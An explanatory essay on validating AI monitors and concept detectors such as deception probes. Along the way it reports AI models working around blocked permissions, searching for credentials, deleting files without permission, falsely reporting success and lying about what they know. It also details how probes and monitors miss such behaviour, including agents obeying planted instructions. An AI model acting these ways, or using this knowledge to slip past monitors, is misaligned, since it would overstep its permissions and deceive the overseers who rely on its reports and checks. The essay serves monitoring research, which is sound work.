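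The two methods gave different results in the case of the blocked permissions setting. While the secrecy and policy-violation features were active, the verbaliser's output described the workaround as legitimate and "the right call". Anthropic's explanation that the features tracked the circumvention and not guilt would reconcile these results, but Anthropic proposed it after seeing both. A convergence test provides stronger evidence if the researchers write down beforehand what would count as disagreement. Anthropic also warns that the verbaliser's output can contain invented details, and the two methods aren't fully independent because both use the same activations.

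Two measures of a concept can also disagree because its name covers two different things. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) added the same vectors to models' activations while the models filled in questionnaires about risk and while they performed risky tasks. The directions that controlled what the models reported about themselves were largely separate from those that controlled what they did. A "risk-taking" detector that matches coders' labels of questionnaire answers might therefore not help predict whether a model will gamble.

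### Pushing on the concept

Measures in psychology often have to rest on correlations, but researchers can directly change a language model's activations. Adding a direction to the activations is called steering, and removing one is called ablation. If a feature represents wrongdoing, we might expect adding more of it to produce more wrongdoing.

Anthropic found that strongly amplifying features associated with a transgressive action often made the action less likely. In one case where the model searched for credentials, amplifying a feature for unsafe and risky code strongly suppressed the search, and the model often refused outright. Anthropic's explanation is that amplifying the feature makes the transgression more salient to the model, which can lead it to stop. In other contexts, amplifying such features made the behaviour more likely.

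A researcher who required steering to increase the behaviour would have rejected this feature. According to Anthropic, the feature is fine and represents "this is risky" rather than "do this". It is active during risky acts because the model represents those acts as risky, just as people feel most guilty while breaking rules, even though guilt also stops people from breaking them.

Steering the model along directions for peaceful and relaxed emotions made it deliberate less and take more destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. These directions were also more active than usual just before destructive actions in ordinary transcripts. The "relaxed" direction might therefore help to warn of destructive behaviour, even though coders would not accept "relaxed" as a definition of it.

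Steering can also mislead, because a large enough push along a merely correlated direction can change a model's behaviour. *A necessity check for linear safety probes* proposes also removing the direction to see whether the behaviour weakens. *Probing is not enough* applied this check to a direction already known to control refusals. Removing it cut refusals from 79% to 47% of cases, while removing a random direction changed almost nothing.

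Deception probes have a mixed record on such tests:

- Glover, in *Caught and Corrected*, reports a single direction that both detects deception (AUROC 0.84 to 0.97 across four models) and pushes a model back to honesty when added to its activations.
- Harabor, Ye and colleagues, in *Ghost Hunt*, took the questions behind Anthropic's highly accurate defection probes and built steering directions for 16 other models with hidden triggers. Steering along them worked no better than steering along random directions.
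- *Probing is not enough* cites a study of evaluation awareness, meaning a model's recognition that it is being tested. The probe had an AUROC of about 0.83, but steering along its direction recovered less than 5% of the behaviour.

Ghosh's experiment with personas from the year 1500 is the clearest case of a probe that predicts a model's answer without capturing its cause. The truth probes' scores shifted along with the models' answers, but removing the truth directions from the activations reduced the persona's effect on the answers by at most 13%. Scores from a probe placed where the model gives its answer correlated with that answer at 0.82 to 0.94, yet the probe accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect. Ghosh tested only linear probes and is less sure of the mechanism than of the effect.

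A control used in *When Roleplaying, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) would help show what those probes respond to. The paper also applies truth probes to models playing historical figures. It compares two sets of statements on matched topics, all of them false today, where the figure would have believed one set and rejected the other. If a probe's score rises equally for both sets, the persona has weakened the model's distinction between true and false in general. If it rises only for the statements the figure would have believed, the probe is tracking the persona's beliefs.

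### Does a monitor need to find the cause?

A detector only needs to predict a concept to be useful for raising an alarm, just as sailors used barometers to predict storms, which barometers don't cause. If a probe reliably scores high when coders find deception, a team deciding which transcripts to read doesn't need to know whether the model uses the probe's direction to deceive.

Tests establish a probe's reliability only for the conditions they cover. A barometer works everywhere because the physics linking pressure to storms is the same everywhere, but nobody has comparable knowledge about a probe whose direction plays little part in producing the behaviour. Further training might change how the model deceives without changing the direction, and the probe would then stop working without any visible sign. Evidence that the direction contributes to the behaviour gives some reason to expect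 the link to last, but it doesn't guarantee this, since Anthropic's features pushed behaviour in opposite ways in different contexts. Retesting the probe on new models and new material is a more direct check, and every monitor needs it whatever the causal results.

Claims about a model's mind need causal evidence as well as good predictions. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*, a philosophy paper, lists "use" among the conditions for belief, meaning that an internal representation counts as a belief only if the system typically uses it in generating output. By that standard, Ghosh's truth probes did not isolate the beliefs behind the persona's answers, however accurate their predictions were. Good predictions on new material are enough to support the claim "this transcript resembles ones that coders called deceptive", but not "the model knew this was false". Many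 published detectors have names that imply the second kind of claim but have only predictive evidence behind them.

### What a detector adds to reading the text

Even a valid detector may be redundant. Psychologists test for this by checking whether a new measure improves on what a cheaper one already provides, a property they call incremental validity. For a concept detector, the obvious comparison is with another language model that reads the transcript.

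A contest in July 2026 compared lie detectors with and without access to a model's internals. Nineteen teams tried to detect lies told by models from three families. In one track, detectors could read the conversations, put questions to the model being tested and use a small trusted model as a judge. The other track also gave them the tested model's activations and output probabilities. EleutherAI, a research group that led for most of the month, reported in an August retrospective that its average AUROC on the validation data was 0.926 without the internals and 0.945 with them. The team that overtook it on the last day scored roughly 0.95 and 0.97. Access to the internals added about 0.02 for both teams.

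Probes can account for only part of that small gain. EleutherAI's entry in the second track added two signals to its text method. The first was the suspect model's probabilities of answering yes or no when asked whether its reply was honest. The second was a single probe, used only if the transcript involved tools and the judge found no factual claims to check. In one of the six combinations of model and dataset, the version with these signals scored 0.905, against 0.923 for the text method alone.

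EleutherAI was this cautious because its probes kept failing on new material. After the contest, it tested five of them on 28 datasets. Each probe did very well on at least one dataset but fell below chance on at least one other, rating lies as more honest than truths.

The text judge's success needs the same scrutiny as a probe's. EleutherAI built a set of 120 conversations in which Gemma 3 27B always gave the same reply, that it was sorry and didn't know the answer. In half of them this was a lie, because Gemma had answered the question correctly five times out of five when asked separately. Nothing in the replies could reveal which were lies, but three judges still reached AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. They seem to have done so by checking whether they could answer the question themselves, since models trained on similar text tend to be able to answer similar questions. Using only whether the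 judge could answer the question to classify the replies gave an AUROC of about 0.82.

Coders may therefore learn something from a bare denial when the question has a public answer. A person, too, could guess that a large model knows the capital of France and is lying when it says it doesn't. But when the denials were about the model itself, the judges did no better than chance. A probe that separates these 120 conversations may be detecting easy questions rather than lies, so the researcher should include easy questions that the model answers honestly.

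The contest probably understates what access to a model's internals can add. Most of its lies were false statements about checkable facts, which best suit detectors that read only the text. EleutherAI notes that omissions and slanted reports in long tasks were largely missing. But probes also rely on the text more than their access to activations might suggest. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tested probes for sandbagging, sycophancy and bias, and removed instructions, reasoning and other text that revealed the behaviour from each transcript. AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. The probes lost much of their accuracy when the text didn't reveal the behaviour, which is when monitoring a model's hidden states is most valuable.

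Separate scores for a probe and a text reader don't show how much the probe adds. Suppose a text reader catches 80 of 100 deceptive transcripts and a probe catches 70. If the reader also catches all 70, the probe adds nothing. If the probe catches the 20 that the reader missed and 50 of the others, the two together catch all 100. A comparison should report how many deceptive transcripts only the probe catches, and how many honest ones only the probe flags. Coders can settle some of these cases if they have records to check the model's claims against. When no record contains the evidence, the researcher needs models with verified beliefs, such as those Cooney and colleagues built.

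## How many alarms are correct when the behaviour is rare?

Suppose a company runs a deception detector on 100,000 transcripts, of which 100 contain deception. The detector has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, which would be good compared with the results of the studies so far. It correctly flags 90 of the 100 deceptive transcripts, but it also flags 999 of the 99,900 transcripts without deception. Only 90 of its 1,089 alarms are therefore correct, a precision of 8.3%.

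When innocent transcripts outnumber deceptive ones by 999 to 1, most alarms from a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate are false, because 1% of the innocent transcripts is far more than 90% of the deceptive ones. This surprises many people, since those rates make the detector sound nearly always right.

### Bayes' rule for alarms

Write r for recall, f for the false-positive rate and P for prevalence. A share rP of all transcripts are deceptive and flagged, and a share f(1 − P) are innocent and flagged. Precision is the deceptive share divided by the total:

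precision = rP / (rP + f(1 − P)) = 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.00999) = 0.083

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, and it is easier to use with odds. Before any alarm, the odds that a transcript is deceptive are 1 to 999. An alarm is 90 times as likely for a deceptive transcript as for an innocent one (90% against 1%), so it multiplies the odds by 90. That gives 90 to 999, or about 1 to 11. The multiplier is the same at any prevalence. Zhang and colleagues found false reports of success in about 2% of real coding sessions. At that prevalence, 65% of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

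Improving recall barely raises precision when the behaviour is rare. If the detector caught all 100 deceptive transcripts, its precision would rise only to 9.1%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% instead would raise precision to 47%, and cutting it to 0.01%, or one false alarm per 10,000 non-deceptive transcripts, would raise it to 90%.

Whether it is acceptable for only 8.3% of alarms to be correct depends on what happens after an alarm. If a person reviews each flagged transcript, they read 1,089 transcripts instead of 100,000 and see 90 of the 100 deceptive ones. If each alarm suspends a user's account, about 11 of every 12 suspensions are of innocent users.

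A common remedy is to have a slower, more careful reader check each alarm. If that reader also had 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, and its errors were independent of the detector's, 81 real cases and about 10 false alarms would remain, a precision of 89%. In practice the errors will overlap, because a lesson on blackmail that fools a probe is also more likely than most transcripts to fool a second reader. Kramár and colleagues tested a related arrangement in which a probe decides the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to a language model. The combination made fewer weighted errors than the language model alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars were wide.

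### The same detector at different prevalences

Kappa falls as prevalence falls when it compares a detector with the truth, just as it does when it compares two coders. In the example, the detector classifies 98,991 of the 100,000 transcripts correctly, or 98.991%. A detector that flagged the same number at random would classify 98.813% correctly. Kappa is therefore (0.98991 − 0.98813) / (1 − 0.98813), or 0.15.

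On a balanced test set of 1,000 deceptive and 1,000 innocent transcripts, the detector catches 900 of the deceptive ones and wrongly flags 10 of the innocent ones. Its accuracy is 94.5%, compared with 50% expected by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.89. The table shows results for the rates of deception in between, with 100,000 transcripts at each rate.

| Prevalence | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision | Kappa with the truth |
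|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45,000 | 500 | 98.9% | 0.89 |
| 10% | 9,000 | 900 | 90.9% | 0.89 |
| 1% | 900 | 990 | 47.6% | 0.62 |
| 0.1% | 90 | 999 | 8.3% | 0.15 |
| 0.01% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% | 0.02 |

If a developer reports the top row but deploys the detector in the conditions of the fourth, the published figure is arithmetically correct but almost useless for predicting what the people handling alarms will see.

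A benchmark with a large share of harmful cases can unintentionally make a monitor's alarms look more reliable than they would be in use. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested language models that read an AI agent's transcript and score each step for harm. One monitor caught 96% of 1,059 harmful transcripts and flagged 13% of 525 innocent ones, so about 94% of its alarms were correct. If only one transcript in 1,000 were harmful, fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct. Pramod and colleagues report recall at a fixed false-positive rate because misuse is rare in the world but not in a benchmark built to study it.

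When the behaviour is rare, most of a human coder's marks can also be wrong. Suppose a coder finds all 100 deceptive transcripts in the example but also marks 1% of the innocent ones, for 1,099 marks in total. A perfect detector would flag only the 100 real cases, so its recall measured against this coder would appear to be 9%. Having a second person reread the 1,099 marked transcripts would remove many of these errors with little extra work.

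### What AUROC leaves out

AUROC gives real and innocent cases equal weight, however rare the real ones are. An AUROC of 0.99 means a real case outscores 99% of innocent ones on average. Among 99,900 innocent transcripts, an average of 999 would therefore score above each real case.

AUROC also summarises performance across every possible threshold, including ones nobody would use, such as those that flag half of all innocent transcripts. Suppose every real case gets the same score, which is higher than the scores of 92% of innocent cases. The AUROC is then 0.92. A threshold that flags 10% of innocent cases catches every real case, but one that flags 5% catches none.

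*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to do what it was trained to refuse. For one family of attacks on Llama-3, a detector had an AUROC of 0.918 but caught only one attack in 500 at a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless prompts. With Llama-2, the same detector caught 11% of these attacks when it flagged 5.4% of harmless prompts, and all of them when it flagged 7.6%. The attacks had nearly identical scores, just below the threshold.

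The detector with the highest AUROC can miss more attacks than another detector when the threshold is set for few false alarms. On Llama-3, the detector with the highest average AUROC across 12 families of attack (0.962) caught 17% of attacks at a threshold meant for 1% false alarms. A plain linear probe with a lower average AUROC (0.938) caught 42%, the most of any activation-based or gradient-based detector in the study.

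### From a score to an alarm policy

A score can be used for monitoring only after someone decides when to raise an alarm and what the alarm applies to. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, proposes writing these decisions down as an eight-part specification before the test. The results have to be interpreted differently if any part changes.

One test used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent works on a task and a tool returns text containing a planted instruction. The monitor had to predict whether the agent would follow that instruction. The table shows how the specification applied.

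| Part | What it settles | In the AgentDojo test |
|---|---|---|
| Target | What the score predicts | Whether the agent carries out the planted instruction |
| Observability | What a monitor without activations could read at that point | Everything up to and including the tool's text |
| Identity | What may not appear in both training and test data | The user's task |
| Timing | When the monitor takes its score | At the agent's first step after reading the tool's text |
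| Unit | What one alarm counts against | One case, consisting of ten attempts at the same task |
| Comparator | What the activation monitor competes with | A text classifier combined with forecasts from a larger language model |
| Calibration | Which cases set the threshold, and by what rule | 100 separate cases with safe attempts, at 95% confidence |
| Cost | What monitoring, alarms and misses cost | Counts of false alarms and catches, but no measure of reviewers' time |

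In the test, 75 cases contained at least one safe attempt and 38 contained at least one unsafe attempt, meaning one in which the agent obeyed the planted instruction. Many cases contained both. A case counted as a false alarm if any of its safe attempts crossed the threshold, and as a catch if any of its unsafe attempts did.

One monitor, which averaged activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.922. At the threshold fixed in advance for 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 unsafe cases, and at the 10% threshold it caught four. The AUROC measures how well the monitor ranks individual attempts, while the other figures count cases, so they don't describe quite the same task. The study also tested this monitor as a secondary analysis, and 38 cases fell short of its own minimum of 40. Still, the sample is large enough to rule out good performance at the 5% threshold, because a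 monitor that caught 8% of such cases would miss all 38 only about 4% of the time.

The study's main monitors failed in a different way, by raising too many false alarms. One was the activation monitor, which read only the last token, and the other combined it with the text-based comparator. At a threshold meant to allow a 10% false-alarm rate, each caught over half of the unsafe cases, but their false-alarm rates were 18.7% (14 of 75) and 20.0% (15 of 75). Gao calculates that 14 or more false alarms would occur by chance only about 0.2% of the time if the test cases resembled the calibration cases. The two sets probably differed in some way, even though they came from the same benchmark and agent.

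False alarms were also unevenly spread across tasks. At the 5% threshold, the text-based comparator flagged 2.7% of all cases with safe attempts, but both false alarms came from tasks involving the messaging program Slack, where the rate was 14.3%. A company that had promised its customers a false-alarm rate of at most 5% would have exceeded that limit for some of them.

Activations can still be useful for raising alarms. In another of Gao's tests, monitors had to recognise prompts where a lot was at stake for the user. At the 5% threshold, a monitor that used both text and activations caught 64% of these prompts, while one that used only text caught 38%. Both flagged under 1% of ordinary prompts.

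In a test of predicting refusals, Gao also trained a monitor to do well at low false-positive rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, while its recall at the 10% threshold rose from 78% to 81% with fewer false alarms. This was an exploratory result on data Gao had already examined, and a version aimed at 5% did worse than the original. Still, it shows that AUROC and recall at a given threshold can move in opposite directions.

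### False alarms across a long task

Agents take many steps, and a monitor that checks each one has many chances to be wrong. Suppose it wrongly flags 5% of innocent steps, and its errors are independent. An innocent task with ten steps then has a 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, chance of raising no false alarms. The other 40% of such tasks get at least one. With 20 steps, this rises to 64%.

Steps in the same task are seldom independent. With a false-positive rate of 5% per step and ten steps per task, the share of tasks that get a false alarm depends on how the false alarms cluster. If their cause is present throughout a task, the monitor may flag all ten steps or none, and 5% of tasks get a false alarm. At the other extreme, if no two false alarms fall in the same task, 50% of tasks get one. An operator therefore can't work out how many tasks the monitor will interrupt from the per-step rate alone.

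The effect on precision can be large. If the 1% false-positive rate in the opening example applied to each step, and each transcript had ten independent steps, the detector would flag 9.6% of innocent transcripts. Even if it still caught 90% of deceptive transcripts, fewer than 1% of the transcripts it flagged would be deceptive.

The solution is to set the threshold using whole tasks. The researcher takes the highest score in each innocent task and chooses a threshold that few of those scores exceed. Alfano and colleagues calibrated their cyber-misuse probe on whole conversations because one false flag can interrupt a harmless session.

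This makes the threshold stricter, which lowers recall. When Gao counted one attempt per case in the AgentDojo test, the text-based monitor caught 5 of 14 unsafe cases at the 5% setting. With ten attempts per case, it caught 2 of 38. These counts are small, but they show why an operator must decide what an alarm counts against before comparing monitors.

### Certifying a threshold

A threshold that produces no false alarms on 20 innocent transcripts may still produce many on the next 1,000. We can use a short argument to work out how many innocent transcripts are needed to rule this out.

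Suppose a researcher scores m independent innocent cases, sets the threshold at the highest score, and flags only transcripts that score above it. The aim is a false-positive rate of at most 5%. Consider the top-scoring 5% of all innocent cases that the monitor could ever meet. If even one of the m cases comes from that group, the threshold is high enough. The method fails only if all m cases come from the other 95%, and the chance of that is 0.95^m. For 95% confidence, this chance must be no more than 0.05:

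0.95^m ≤ 0.05, so m ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) = 58.4

The researcher needs 59 innocent cases. The same calculation for other target rates gives the following numbers, each close to 3 divided by the rate.

| Highest acceptable false-positive rate | Independent innocent cases needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The false-alarm rate in the last row would give 90% precision in the opening example. A researcher with only 299 innocent cases can certify a false-alarm rate of 1%, and at that rate 11 of every 12 alarms are false.

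These are the minimum numbers of cases, and with so few, the threshold must be set at the highest score from any case without the behaviour. With more cases, the researcher can allow a few such scores above the threshold with the same confidence. For a 5% rate, 93 cases allow one. Gao had 372 in the refusal test, enough to allow 11, so a single odd transcript could not determine the threshold.

The hardest requirement to meet is that the cases be independent. Ten attempts at one task count as one case, and so do 50 messages from one conversation. Gao's fourth test, of agents using business software, had 173 completed runs in its test set, but only 23 independent groups of innocent tasks were available for calibration. That is too few to certify even a 10% false-positive rate, so the monitor had no threshold and raised no alarms. Its false-positive rate was therefore zero, but reporting that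 figure would have been misleading.

The calibration transcripts also must not contain the behaviour. A random batch of 2,995 transcripts with a prevalence of 0.1% contains about three real cases. If one of them has the highest score and nobody removes it, the threshold will be set at its score, and the monitor will miss any real case that scores lower. People should therefore read at least the highest-scoring transcripts before setting the threshold.

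Certifying a monitor's threshold limits false alarms but does not guarantee that the monitor will catch unsafe cases. The monitor that caught none of the 38 unsafe cases had a properly certified threshold.

### Why thresholds shift after testing

The 95% confidence holds only if the innocent transcripts the detector is applied to come from the same source as the ones used to set the threshold, and often they don't. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for 5% false alarms using a curated collection of instructions, then applied them to prompts from real users of a chatbot. Across four models, a linear probe flagged 12% to 20% of the harmless prompts, and the detector that had missed 499 of 500 attacks flagged 12% to 27%. This happened partly because both detectors had used other prompts from the curated collection as their examples of harmless text. They therefore gave such prompts unusually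 low scores, which made the thresholds too low for real users' prompts.

Resetting the thresholds on real users' prompts brought false alarms back to around 5% but lowered recall. For the linear probe on the model Vicuna, average recall across the 12 attack families fell from 77% to 40%. Much of the original recall had depended on a false-alarm rate three times higher than intended.

Prompt length can have an even larger effect. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind chose thresholds using short prompts, then tested their probes on harmless coding prompts averaging over 900,000 tokens.

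| Way of combining token scores | False alarms, short coding prompts | False alarms, very long prompts | Missed attacks, very long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| Highest scores, 20 sets of weights | 1.12% | 82.1% | 0% |
| Highest average in a sliding window | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% |

The three probes perform similarly on short harmless prompts. On very long prompts, only the sliding-window probe keeps both false alarms and misses low, and Kramár and colleagues selected it for further experiments. Training a probe directly on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much. Their results show that a threshold that looks safe on short test prompts can flag four out of five harmless long ones.

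A shift in the data can also lower the false-alarm rate. Alfano and colleagues set their probe's threshold to flag 5% of deliberately challenging harmless conversations. The probe flagged 5.4% of similar conversations in the test set and 5.7% of harmless questions about cybersecurity, but only 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions. If one session in 1,000 were harmful and the probe caught 90% of those, its precision would be 14% at the false-alarm rate for ordinary coding and under 2% at the rate for the challenging conversations. Estimating precision therefore requires harmless transcripts in roughly the same mix as in deployment.

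Some innocent transcripts are hard to classify because they are nearly harmful. Pramod and colleagues took transcripts in which an agent helped with a harmful plan and rewrote the agent's first harmful step as a refusal. With most of the models tested, monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these rewritten transcripts, at thresholds meant to flag at most 10% of ordinary innocent ones. The alarms came before the refusal, often on preparatory steps. They are false alarms under a codebook that covers only what the agent does, but a team looking for malicious users might want all of them.

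Thresholds can also miss their target false-alarm rate because of how the monitor scores transcripts. Pramod and colleagues set one threshold per monitor from 58 innocent transcripts, aiming for 10% false alarms. On the remaining 525, the rates ranged from 1.3% to 13.0%. The monitors gave whole-number scores from 1 to 10, averaged over five readings, so many transcripts had the same score. Moving the threshold past a tied group changes whether the whole group is flagged. When false alarms were limited to 2%, five of six combinations of monitor and attack type had no usable threshold with the model Gemma 4, because too many innocent transcripts shared the highest scores.

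The small calibration set made this worse. A target false-alarm rate of 10% leaves about six of the 58 innocent transcripts above the threshold, with no margin in case the true rate is higher than the sample suggests. Gao's rule would have left only one, to give 95% confidence that the true rate is at most 10%.

### When the model changes

A probe reads the activations of a particular model, and developers update their models often. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) kept probes and thresholds fixed while replacing the model with a newer public version. The thresholds were meant to flag 1% of harmless prompts. The share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in one. The largest increase was from 1.01% to 15.12%.

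AUROC changed by no more than 0.006 in any of these 11 comparisons. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the ranking of prompts stays the same, but more harmless prompts cross the fixed threshold. A team that checked only AUROC after the update would miss the increase in false alarms. In the opening example, a false-positive rate of 15.12% would produce about 15,100 false alarms, and precision would be below 1% even if the detector caught every real case.

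After the model is updated, the team can reset the threshold without new labels. It runs the harmless prompts that set the original threshold through the updated model and sets a new threshold from their scores. Shire and Kim found that this brought the false-positive rate back to within about 4% of its target, on average, in the nine comparisons where they report the result.

Retraining the detector causes the same problem because the new version may use a different range of scores. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) describes a method from Cisco's AI security group that recalibrates scores on harmless samples so that each score keeps the same false-positive rate across releases. On one held-out set, actual rates were within 2.3% of their targets for targets from 10% down to 0.1%, so a target of 0.1% gave an actual rate between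 about 0.098% and 0.102%. At a target of 0.01%, the error was 7.2% of the target. The method assumes that harmless traffic changes slowly, which Berlin considers reasonable in computer security, where attacks change much faster.

Recalibrating on harmless material controls only the false alarms. An update that makes real cases harder to distinguish will also lower recall. The team can't detect that with harmless prompts, however many it uses, so it also has to run the updated monitor on labelled examples of the behaviour.

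## How should a comparison with human coders be sampled and scored?

A study's reported recall and precision depend on which transcripts the coders read, what they knew about the detector's output, and how the researcher combined their labels. A researcher who makes these choices after seeing the results can easily pick the ones that make the detector look better, even without meaning to.

### The order of the steps

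A sound comparison goes in this order:

1. Freeze the detector and the codebook. For the detector, this includes the threshold and the way of combining token scores. If the researcher adjusts either after seeing the coders' labels, the test transcripts have become training data.
2. Draw a probability sample from real use, in which every transcript has a known chance of selection above zero. Knowing these chances lets the researcher work out results for all the traffic.
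3. Give coders the transcripts in random order, without the detector's scores or the reason for selecting each one.
4. Have at least two people label every transcript, working alone.
5. Calculate reliability from these separate labels, then have the coders or an expert resolve the disagreements.
6. Unseal the detector's scores and compare them with the final labels.

*The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a single-author literature review, gives a small example of steps 2 and 3. It used a screening rule to decide which of 2,710 papers to include. To check the rule, the author randomly drew 120 papers that the rule had accepted and 120 that it had rejected, then shuffled them together. A separate rater applied the written criteria without seeing the rule's decisions and agreed with them on 76.7% of the papers.

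Unsealing the scores before step 5 and rechecking only the transcripts where the detector and the coders differ takes much less work, but it corrects only the coders' mistakes that count against the detector. If the coders and the detector both missed a deceptive transcript, nobody looks at it again. When the recheck is accurate, any remaining errors can only favour the detector.

In a simulation from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Correcting disagreements between noisy human-annotated data and predictions*, coders were right 80% of the time, and a third coder settled disputes between the first two. Scoring an automatic labeller against these labels understated its recall as 0.63, when its true recall was 0.77. After another coder rechecked only the disagreements with the labeller, its recall was overstated as 0.80. This was one run with 100 documents, so the exact figures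 mean little. A researcher who rechecks labels after unsealing should also include a random sample of the agreements.

### Why coders must read unflagged transcripts

In the earlier example of 100,000 transcripts, the detector flagged 1,089, of which 90 were deceptive. Coders who read all 1,089 can measure its precision, 8.3%, but not its recall, which depends on how many deceptive transcripts are among the 98,911 it did not flag.

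Suppose they also read 1,000 of the unflagged transcripts, chosen at random, and find no deception. By the same calculation as for certifying a threshold, up to about 3 in 1,000 of the unflagged transcripts could still be deceptive at 95% confidence. That is about 297 of the 98,911, so the detector's recall could be as low as

90 / (90 + 297) = 23%

To show that recall is at least 50%, the coders would have to read about 3,300 unflagged transcripts and find no deception in any of them.

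A single estimate of recall can be badly misleading here. In the example, the detector missed ten transcripts, so its true recall is 90%, but no random sample of 1,000 can give an estimate close to that. The sample has about a 90% chance of containing none of the ten, which gives an estimate of 100%. If it contains one, that transcript is counted as about 100 misses, and the estimate drops to 48%.

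Lawyers have the same problem when they search millions of documents for the ones relevant to a lawsuit. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, points out that people who check their own search have a perverse incentive to use a small sample, because it is less likely to turn up a document they missed. The recall estimate can also be too high on average. In one of Webber's examples, a search retrieves 2,000 documents, of which 1,000 are relevant, and leaves behind 100,000, of which 3,000 are relevant. True recall is 25%, but reviewers who sampled 100 documents from each group would estimate 31% on average.

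Webber therefore recommends reporting an interval for recall. The method uses the samples to simulate many plausible totals of relevant documents in the retrieved and unretrieved groups. It then calculates recall for each simulated pair and reports the range of the middle 95%. In Webber's tests, this range contained the true recall about as often as it should, while the usual method, based on a bell curve, often gave ranges that contained it too rarely.

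### Sampling by score

If the detector works at all, most of the deceptive transcripts it misses should have scores just below the threshold. The coders can look there more often, as long as the researcher corrects for this afterwards. Here is one way to divide the 100,000 transcripts:

| Detector score | Transcripts | Coders read | Each one read stands for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,089 | 1,089 | 1 |
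| Just below the threshold | 1,911 | 500 | 3.8 |
| Lower | 97,000 | 500 | 194 |

Suppose eight of the ten missed transcripts are in the middle row. The coders now have a more than 90% chance of finding at least one of the ten, compared with about 10% with a simple random sample of 1,000. If they find two in the middle row and none in the bottom row, the estimated number of misses is 2 × 3.8, or about eight, and the estimated recall is 92%.

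This design is weakest in the bottom row. Finding a single deceptive transcript there would add 194 to the estimated misses and lower the estimated recall to 31%. Even if the coders found none, the row could still contain about 582 (3/500 of 97,000), so recall could be as low as 13%. This lower bound is below the 23% from the simple random sample because the coders read only half as many low-scoring transcripts.

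Sampling by score is efficient only to the extent that the score is informative, which is what the study is meant to test. A kind of deception that the detector can't recognise will mostly be in the bottom row, where scores are lowest. The researcher should keep a large random sample from that row. The researcher could also choose extra transcripts from it using something other than the detector, such as user complaints or a language model that reads the text.

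Pinterest uses a smoother version of this method to estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that has run daily for over a year. In the standard setting, an item's chance of selection is proportional to

views × (risk score + ε)

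where ε is a small positive constant that keeps even the lowest-scoring items in the draw. The estimate then divides each item's contribution by its chance of selection. The risk score affects which items the system labels, but never counts as a label itself. If the score becomes less accurate, the estimates usually become less certain without becoming biased.

Unequal weights make estimates less precise. Dobi and colleagues track this loss with the effective sample size, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For the 1,000 unflagged transcripts in the table, this is about 520. They advise watching this number together with the count of real violations found, because relying more on the risk score when sampling raises the count but, past a certain point, makes the estimates much worse.

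Kappa and precision also need these weights. *The Illusion of Replacement* reports a kappa of 0.53 from a check of 240 papers, half accepted by its rule and half rejected. The author chose equal groups so that chance agreement would be 50%, which makes kappa easier to interpret. But the rule had accepted 69% of the full set of 2,710 papers, so the unweighted kappa describes only the sample. For a detector of rare behaviour, the two values can differ greatly, as with the detector whose kappa was 0.89 on a balanced set and 0.15 in use.

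### Scoring the detector as another coder

One option is to treat the detector as an extra coder and calculate alpha for the whole group, but the result depends on how many people are in the group. If everyone marks the concept about equally often, the group's alpha is roughly the average over all its pairs. Suppose each pair of people has an alpha of 0.70 and the detector has an alpha of 0.40 with each person. With three people and the detector, the group's alpha is 0.55. With eight people and the same detector, it is 0.63.

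Replacing one of the human coders with the detector is more informative, because the change in alpha shows how the swap affects agreement. Alpha is 0.70 for three people and falls to 0.50 for two people and the detector.

### Scoring it against a consensus label

Most studies instead compare the detector with a single agreed label for each transcript, reached by majority vote or discussion. Of these methods, only this one gives recall and precision, which anyone planning to use the detector will need. But these scores are hard to judge without knowing how a typical coder scores against the same consensus. A recall of 75% is poor if a typical coder has 95% and excellent if a typical coder has 70%.

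The researcher can score human coders the same way as the detector, but must compare each coder's labels with the consensus of the other coders, because a consensus that includes a coder's own vote will tend to agree with that coder. Even then, the consensus can be wrong, as van der Velden and colleagues warned.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn this comparison into a formal test. They designed it to decide whether a language model can replace human annotators, but it works for any detector that gives yes-or-no labels. The test requires at least three coders, and Calderon et al. recommend 50 to 100 items.

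The test sets aside one coder, say A, and compares how well A and the detector match the remaining coders on each transcript. Whichever matches more of them wins that transcript, and a tie counts as a win for both. Suppose that out of 100 transcripts, the detector does better on 6, A does better on 10, and they tie on 84. The detector then scores 90% and A scores 94%.

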